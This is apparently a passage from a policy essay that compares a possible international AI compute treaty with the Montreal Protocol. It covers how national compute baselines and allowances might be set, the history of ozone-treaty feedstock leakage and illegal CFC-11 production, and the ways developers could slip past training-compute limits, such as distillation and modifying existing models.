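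If the first country's CFCs were all CFC-12 and its HCFCs all HCFC-22, its HCFC baseline is about 63 million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, and 15% of that is 9.5 million. Adding this to an assumed average of 20 million tonnes of HFCs in 2011–2013 gives an HFC baseline of 29.5 million. The country's limit from 2036 is 15% of that baseline, or 4.4 million tonnes, of which about 0.7 million comes from the CFC-12 it used in 1989. Russia and four other former Soviet republics add 25% of their HCFC baselines instead of 15%.

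### Moving allowances between countries

The parties could soften these allocations by transferring production. The original text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol*, allowed a transfer only if at least one of the two countries had produced less than 25,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and the purpose was "industrial rationalization". In practice, this meant letting a company close a plant that the cuts had made uneconomic and concentrate its output elsewhere. The current text lets any party transfer any part of its production allowance for most groups of controlled substances.

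If one country may produce 100 ODP-tonnes and another 300, the first can close its only plant and transfer its allowance to the second, which can then make 400. The first country's consumption limit stays the same, so its factories can import what they used to buy at home. Consumption allowances are much harder to transfer. Developed countries may transfer them only for HCFCs, and only if the country giving up the allowance consumed no more than 0.25 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989. Members of the European Union may also meet their consumption limits jointly.

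Rivals would object to such transfers far more in an AI treaty than in the ozone treaty. CFCs do the same damage whichever country makes them. But if an American ally transferred its compute quota to the United States, China would face a stronger competitor even though the world total had not changed.

### Who has the compute now

An AI treaty that copied the 1986 baseline would start from a very uneven distribution. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Other ways of counting give different shares:

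| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Computing capacity acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | not given |
| Number of AI chips | not given | about 18% |
| Performance of known AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The second and third rows come from 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. The last row comes from an older Epoch AI dataset. China's share is much larger by number of chips than by computing capacity because it relies on less powerful chips. If governments divided a quota of 10 million H100-equivalents by past share, China would receive 1 million based on computing capacity or 1.8 million based on number of chips.

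Baselines could be uncertain even for a single site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They inferred its power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably holds. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a roughly fourfold range. Inspectors on site could make a much more accurate count, but it would miss any chips that ran in an earlier base year and have since been removed.

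The choice of baseline date matters as much as the count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. A clause like Article 2(6) could raise the last figure to 141,000 by including two more Huawei buildings, one awaiting its servers and the other under construction. The United States would probably gain more from such a clause, since it has been adding far more capacity than China.

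Governments would also have to decide whether smuggled chips count toward a country's baseline. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing capacity, so excluding these chips would cut its baseline by the same share. Including them would reward smuggling, and China would have to admit to having them to claim the larger allowance.

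Rented chips pose a similar problem. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was one of the largest customers of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. This capacity would raise China's baseline if the treaty assigned chips to the user's country, but other countries' baselines if it assigned them to the country where they are located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner, which would credit most of this capacity to American companies wherever the data centres are.

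### One quota divided three ways

Suppose three countries together own 12 million H100-equivalents and agree to halve that to 6 million. Country A has 9 million chips and 300 million people, country B has 2 million chips and 1.2 billion people, and country C has 1 million chips and 1.5 billion people. The allowances below are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Chips now | By past share | Per head | Equal ceiling |
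|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Country B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Country C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Limits based on past share would cut every country's chips by half. Limits based on population would cut country A's chips by 93% and let country C triple its own. An equal ceiling for every country would cut country A's chips by 78%, leave country B's unchanged and let country C double its own. Which limit is fair depends on whether a government thinks fairness means equal sacrifice, equal treatment of people or equal treatment of states.

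Country C may not be able to afford 3 million chips. If the treaty allowed transfers, it could sell much of its allowance back to country A, which would then keep more of its lead but pay for it. Country B might oppose this for the same reason China would oppose transfers from American allies.

The MIRI draft avoids most of this argument because its ceilings on training runs and unmonitored clusters are the same everywhere and need no baseline. The ceilings would restrict the leading countries most. The United States would have to stop its most advanced training, while a country whose developers have never trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would not have to stop anything it already does. But because the draft sets no national totals, the United States would still have much more usable compute than China.

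### Ceilings set by an exporter

National ceilings on AI chips have one brief precedent, which the United States set without a treaty. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy American chips largely without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the rest each had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

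The rule gave every country in the middle group the same basic ceiling, which was easy to calculate but produced strange results. India's ceiling was the same as Malta's, although India has more than 2,000 times as many people. Seventeen members of the European Union, including Poland, had ceilings while the other ten did not. Countries could also exceed the basic ceiling, because small orders didn't count towards it, governments could double it by agreeing to American security terms, and approved companies had separate and larger allowances. The ceiling covered only new purchases, so the rule needed no baseline of installed chips.

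The rule was partly a response to the limits of counting chips by destination. Patel said Chinese companies could access restricted chips through data centres in third countries, and cited Malaysia, which had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply, so we don't know whether the ceilings would have worked. They do show that an exporter with most of the world's supply can allocate chips without anyone's consent, at least for a while. The countries below the ceiling had made no promise and received nothing in return, so they had good reason to look for other suppliers. And since the ceilings were a single government's policy, it could remove them without anyone else's agreement.

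### What the leaders would accept

The strongest argument for grandfathering is that a treaty needs the support of the countries with the most to give up. According to McDonald, firms in the United States and the European Community made 81% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that manufacturers reported to their trade association in 1986. The Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a few large users could have blocked it. If an AI treaty had the same condition but used Epoch AI's estimate of capacity since 2022 in place of consumption, the United States alone could block it. A treaty that divided chips per head, under which a country like A loses 93% of its chips, would probably not get enough ratifications to take effect.

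The case against using present shares as the baseline is that compute is much more valuable to hold than CFCs were. A bigger CFC allowance gave a country's manufacturers a few more years with old equipment, while a bigger compute allowance could mean more AI researchers and a growing military and economic lead, as Parrack expects. China also has less compute partly because the United States has restricted its purchases. Using present shares would turn the advantage created by those export controls into a right under international law, and it is hard to see why China would give up its objection to them.

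China's position might get worse without a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as NVIDIA in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. If that forecast is right, a guaranteed 10% of the world total would be a good offer. But Chinese officials would have to believe the forecast, and a government that expected its chip industry to catch up would refuse a baseline set in the industry's weakest years.

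### Choosing the base year

Grandfathering also rewards countries for building up before the base year ends. The Protocol's negotiators avoided this for developed countries by choosing 1986, which was already over when they met in Montreal. Using 1986 instead of 1987 left little growth out of the baselines, because reported world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose only 7.7% between the two years. The choice mainly disadvantaged newer producers, since output grew by less than 2% in both the United States and the European Community but by 36% elsewhere.

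A past base year would require far deeper cuts for AI. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Returning to the level of one year earlier would mean switching off about 70% of current capacity, and returning to the level of two years earlier would mean switching off about 91%. A future base year would give every country a reason to buy as many chips as possible before that year ended.

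One compromise, modeled on the HFC rules, is to set the baseline at a three-year average. An extra chip installed in the final year then raises the baseline by only a third of a chip. At the rate HFCs were growing, such an average is about 90% of the last year's level. With 3.3-fold growth a year, it is only 46%, so a "freeze" at the baseline would halve the stock. Governments might accept that if everyone's capacity were growing at the same rate, but when rates differ, those growing fastest would lose the most.

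### Does the end point have to be zero?

For CFCs, the advantage of a high baseline was temporary. Under the tightened schedule, a developed country could consume at most five times its 1986 level in total between July 1989 and the ban in 1996. A country with a baseline of 300 ODP-tonnes could therefore use 1,000 more over the whole period than a country with a baseline of 100. After that, neither could use any, apart from agreed essential uses. Because the unfairness was limited, it was easier to overlook.

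The HFC limits, by contrast, never reach zero, so a country whose baseline is three times another's keeps three times the allowance indefinitely. Few governments seem to find this intolerable, probably because the remaining allowances are small and manufacturers have substitutes. Governments can therefore accept grandfathering without a zero end point when the shares matter little to them.

Permanent ratios have a worse record when a great deal depends on them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships, 60% of the British or American figure, a ratio that roughly matched the fleets of the time. Many Japanese naval officers resented it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. AI compute is more like battleships than refrigerants, and nobody proposes to reduce the world's total compute to zero.

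An AI treaty could instead start from past shares and move towards equal ones, which climate campaigners call contraction and convergence. In the three-country example, country A's ceiling could start at 4.5 million H100-equivalents, then fall to 3.25 million after five years and to the equal ceiling of 2 million after ten. Country B's would rise from 1 million to 1.5 million and then 2 million over the same period. Country A would have a reason to sign because its ceiling would fall gradually, and country B would know when the two ceilings were due to become equal.

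However, country A could gain a lasting advantage from ten years with more than its equal share. A past CFC allowance gives a country little power once it stops using CFCs, but a country that used a temporary lead in compute to develop much better AI methods, weapons or chip factories would still have them after the allowances became equal. It might also refuse to make the later cuts. For AI, then, even with an end point of zero, grandfathering would be tolerable only if the transition were too short for the leader to gain such an advantage.

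## How a counted quantity is gamed

Once a treaty gives each country a limited allowance, companies gain from whatever the count leaves out. Some use exclusions that the treaty permits, and others produce the controlled substance without reporting it. Both have happened under the Montreal Protocol on a scale that matters for the ozone layer. Ending the lawful practice requires a change in the rules, whereas unreported production is already prohibited and has to be detected.

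### A lawful exclusion that leaked

The Protocol leaves feedstock out of counted production because factories turn it into other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues explain why this seemed safe in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. In the 1990s the treaty's technical experts estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of the feedstock they produced. They also expected total losses to fall by the year 2000, because carbon tetrachloride was a major feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which manufacturers were about to stop making.

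Neither expectation held. Between 2000 and 2024, the reported use of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock rose 163%. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 1.95 million tonnes. About half was HCFC-22, which is used mainly to make chemically resistant plastics. Makers of electric-car batteries use a polymer made from HCFC-142b. Carbon tetrachloride is now also used to make HFOs, the refrigerants that companies adopt to meet the Kigali limits on HFCs. A measure to protect the climate has therefore increased demand for an ozone-depleting chemical that the treaty doesn't count.

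The leakage estimate was wrong too. Scientists can check it by using atmospheric measurements to estimate the world's emissions of a chemical, then dividing by its reported production. This gives 2–4% for most feedstocks. They can also add up the losses in production (2.5%), distribution (0.5%) and conversion to the final product (0.6%), which total 3.6%. The two methods agree well. For carbon tetrachloride the figure is 4.3%.

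These rates imply emissions of roughly 25,000 ODP-tonnes a year from the 2024 quantities, against about 3,000 at the old rate. TEAP stresses that only a "relatively minor to insignificant quantity" of feedstock escapes. That fairly describes the percentage, but the total is so large that 4% of it is still a lot of gas.

To estimate the effect on the ozone layer, Reimann and colleagues projected the production of each chemical from its trend between 2014 and 2024 and the likely demand for its products. They assumed, for example, that carbon tetrachloride production would grow 4% a year until 2034 and then stay level. They compared three leakage rates, starting in 2024, and used a simple model of the atmosphere to calculate future concentrations. They then combined the chlorine and bromine from all the gases into one measure of their power to destroy ozone over the mid-latitudes, and found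 the year in which that measure would return to its 1980 level.

| Feedstock leakage | Total emissions in 2050, all sources (thousand tonnes of CFC-11-equivalent) | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates (mostly 3.6%) | 63 | 2073 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| None | 15 | 2065 |

The excess leakage therefore delays recovery by about 7 years (range 6 to 11). (These dates are later than the 2040 usually given for ozone itself, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction there.) The delay would be well over 10 years if every feedstock kept growing at its recent rate until 2050. It would be 4 years longer than projected if halon-1301 leaks at 26%, a figure the technical panel has discussed but which is unproven according to the study.

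At a leakage rate of 0.5%, feedstock would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by only a year, so the exclusion was reasonable on the evidence of the time. The mistake was making it permanent without requiring anyone to check the leakage. Governments have to report how much feedstock their countries produce, but not how much escapes. The study would have been much harder without the production figures.

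### What the parties have done about it

In 2024 the parties adopted a decision on minimising feedstock emissions. A year later, several governments proposed asking countries to provide more information voluntarily. According to IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), opponents complained about the extra work and asked what the proposal was for, since the Protocol exempts feedstock. Some doubted that feedstock was causing the higher emissions. The negotiators dropped the request for emissions data from individual processes, but they still could not agree whether to ask the technical panel how feedstock might affect the ozone layer, and the talks ended without a decision. EIA's *Scientific study shows it’s time to close the Montreal Protocol’s feedstock loophole* names India and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents.

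Reimann and colleagues published their study in April 2026. The provisional agenda for the parties' meeting in Kigali that November had no item on feedstock (Ozone Secretariat, *Issues for discussion*, 2026). The technical panel is preparing a longer assessment of the subject.

The exclusion would be hard to narrow even with majority support, because it is part of the treaty's definition of production. Changing it would presumably require an amendment, as adding it did in 1990, rather than just an adjustment.

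### Production that nobody reported

The CFC-11 case involved cheating. By 2010 the treaty had banned production of the gas everywhere except for a few exempted uses. Emissions should then have declined as old foam and refrigerators released what was left in them. Scientists can check this because they know how quickly CFC-11 breaks down:

Emissions in a year = amount that breaks down + change in the amount in the air

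In round figures, if the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of a gas that lasts 55 years on average, about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the amount in the air falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, somebody must have released 70,000 tonnes that year.

*A method for calculating offsets to ozone depletion and climate impacts*, by Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues, describes scientists' warning in May 2018 that emissions had risen unexpectedly after 2012. The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year, and the most likely explanation was new production that no government had reported.

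A global average can't show where a gas comes from. To locate the source, researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, where CFC-11 readings rise sharply when the wind blows from a source. They combined those readings with weather models and traced about 60% of the increase, give or take 40 percentage points, to the area of Shandong and Hebei provinces in eastern China. They found no significant increase elsewhere within the stations' range, but large parts of the world have no station near enough to detect one.

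Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam manufacturers using the banned gas CFC-11. Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Emissions fell substantially during 2018 and 2019, which suggests that publicity and enforcement worked.

Ending the illegal production of CFC-11 did not undo the damage. The technical panel estimated that illegal producers had made 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes between 2007 and 2019, and that about 300,000 tonnes of it were still in foam, from which the gas will escape for decades. Dreyfus and colleagues calculate that offsetting even the lower total would require preventing the emission of 8.4 million tonnes of HCFC-22. The treaty's remaining allowances for that gas, up to 2040, total only about 1.3 million tonnes.

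Still, measured in ODP-tonnes, the extra CFC-11 emissions were only about half the annual feedstock leakage estimated above. The illegal CFC-11 caused an international scandal, and the extra emissions largely stopped within two years of the first warning. The feedstock leakage continues because no government breaks the treaty by allowing it.

Exposing a discrepancy also doesn't oblige anyone to explain it. For example, IISD puts unexplained emissions of HFC-23 at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. In 2025 one delegation wanted the expert panels to look more closely at eastern China, where a large discrepancy began around 2015, but the final decision names no region. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in the regions that lack them.

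### What could play the atmosphere's part for AI

CFC-11 from every source mixes into the same air, which scientists abroad can sample without the suspected country's permission. Computation leaves no similar shared evidence for outsiders to sample, so inspectors would have to combine several weaker checks.

Measuring electricity and heat is the closest thing to a check that governments could make without permission. The draft definitions from If Anyone Builds It would let governments verify the treaty with satellites, thermal imaging and intercepted signals. These methods should work for big sites, since 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, but smaller runs are harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly what a supermarket draws. By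 the rule of thumb for training compute, BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to require inspectors' approval under the MIRI draft. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling, and nobody has published an estimate of how often they would raise false alarms.

Data-centre records reveal more but are less independent. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. Software has used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in those tests had no reason to hide anything, and accuracy drops when a training run is spread over several providers. H100 chips have counters that track their operations, but engineers designed these counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Secure meters could take up to four years to develop and another four to install widely.

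Chips persist, as CFCs do in the air, so a shortfall in the national registers would still be evidence years later, though it wouldn't show what the missing chips had been used for.

Foreign testers could also check whether a released model's abilities are plausible for the compute its developer declared. However, training efficiency varies so widely, even among one company's models, that a developer reporting a tenth of its true compute might just look skilful. Testers also couldn't check models that were kept secret.

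All these checks also take time. Six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first public warning. Late detection is still very useful when harm accumulates slowly, because it stops further damage and deters others. Under a treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophic model, late detection would only deter others.

### Where a training limit leaks

An AI treaty would face the same two problems. A developer might hide a training run, or it might stay within a limit by ordinary methods that the definition doesn't cover. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, American, European and British regulators have no technical way to detect whether a company has avoided a threshold by modifying an existing model, training on another model's outputs or distributing the work.

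**Run-splitting.** The European Union's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, and its preamble mentions pre-training, generating artificial training data, and fine-tuning. A company therefore can't treat the stages of one model's training as separate models. The draft definitions from *If Anyone Builds It* include a networked-cluster rule, which covers chips at several sites that work on the same run.

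These definitions specify what a developer should add up, but an inspector may see only part of it. Each cloud provider's records cover only its own customers, so somebody would have to combine records across companies and borders. Under one proposal, providers would track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold. A treaty body could do the same across providers if companies trusted it with commercially sensitive data.

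**Building on an existing model.** Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold (10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk).

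A proportional rule exempts the many firms that make small changes, but it exempts more when the original model is larger. The MIRI draft instead uses a fixed cap for each later run.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Largest modification exempt under the EU test | MIRI's cap on later training |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 10²³ |
| 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²³ |

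In the last row, a company could use ten times as much compute as the EU's systemic-risk threshold on a modification without becoming a provider under this test. That may be tolerable in a law that already regulates the original developer, but it would be far too loose as a treaty limit, since the strongest models would allow the largest uncounted additions. A fixed cap avoids this, but it needs a rule for adding up successive modifications, including those by different companies. Neither approach reaches people who privately modify a model they have downloaded.

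In distillation, a developer trains a model on text written by a more capable one. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities for a fraction of what that model cost to train, much as a student can learn from a textbook without repeating the research behind it. The amount of compute attributed to the smaller model depends almost entirely on which computation the treaty counts.

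Suppose the stronger model has 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A developer then uses 100 billion tokens of its output to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

| What the treaty counts | Total (FLOP) | Result under MIRI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 4.8 × 10²¹ | No report |
| The above, plus writing the text | 2.5 × 10²² | Approval |
| The above, plus training the stronger model | 6 × 10²⁴ | Ban |

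A literal reading of the MIRI draft's definition of a training run leads to the first row. The AI Act's preamble points to the second, because it includes data generation but doesn't mention training the model that generates the data. Aguirre's broader count leads to the third.

The broadest count, which includes the training of any model that a system learned from, suits a limit on single models because it reflects the work behind the system. It would be wrong for a national quota. If ten small models learned from the same large one, the quota would include the large model's training ten times, and the Montreal Protocol's accounting rules avoid this kind of double-counting. So a treaty with both kinds of limit would need two definitions. It would also need a rule for text of unknown origin, since AI models now write so much of the text on the internet that almost any new model learns from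 some of it.

**Moving effort from training to running.** A limit on training would not cover the computation a finished model uses to answer, or methods such as prompting, which the draft definitions expressly exclude because they don't change a model's parameters. A separate limit on running models could close much of this gap, but inspectors would still have to tell training from running on the same hardware. Falsely labeling one as the other is as serious a problem as an incomplete definition.

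### Which exclusions a treaty can afford

No treaty can count everything, and an exclusion is not a mistake just because something escapes through it. Its cost depends on two figures:

Uncounted harm = amount excluded × share that leaks

For feedstock, the ozone treaty has tracked the first figure but has never required governments to report the second, which turned out to be seven times what the experts had assumed.

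The treaty's rules for methyl bromide, a pesticide, show how regular review can limit exemptions. After the general ban, farmers could continue to use it only if their government nominated a "critical use" and the other parties approved it for a limited time. TEAP reports that the last nomination arrived in 2025. But fumigating goods for quarantine and before shipment has a standing exemption that needs no such approval, and producers made 8,935 tonnes for those purposes in 2024. Governments are still confused about which treatments count as quarantine, and surveys have found the pesticide in uses that are neither approved nor exempt. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because controlling some quarantine pests may require methyl bromide for a long time. But for pre-shipment treatment, the panel considers several alternatives at least as effective and suggests limiting the exemption.

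An AI treaty could apply the stricter procedure to all its exclusions. Each exclusion would have an expiry date, and the parties could renew it only after experts had published an estimate of its leakage. A government that wanted to keep an exclusion would then have to produce evidence, whereas under the ozone treaty the governments that want to narrow one have to persuade all the others.

Small training runs could pass such a review, because inspectors could sample declared data centres, estimate the total compute in exempt runs and test some of the resulting models. Modifications at monitored sites could also pass if the developer had the model tested before and after. For distillation, researchers could train identical small models with and without a stronger model's outputs and measure how much compute the outputs save. Until they have done this at the relevant scale, the cautious choice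 for a per-run limit is to count the stronger model's training compute in full.

A treaty could not count private changes to downloadable models, because nobody can measure how many people make them or how much capability they add. It would have to deal with the risk from these changes before a model is published, while the developer still controls every copy.
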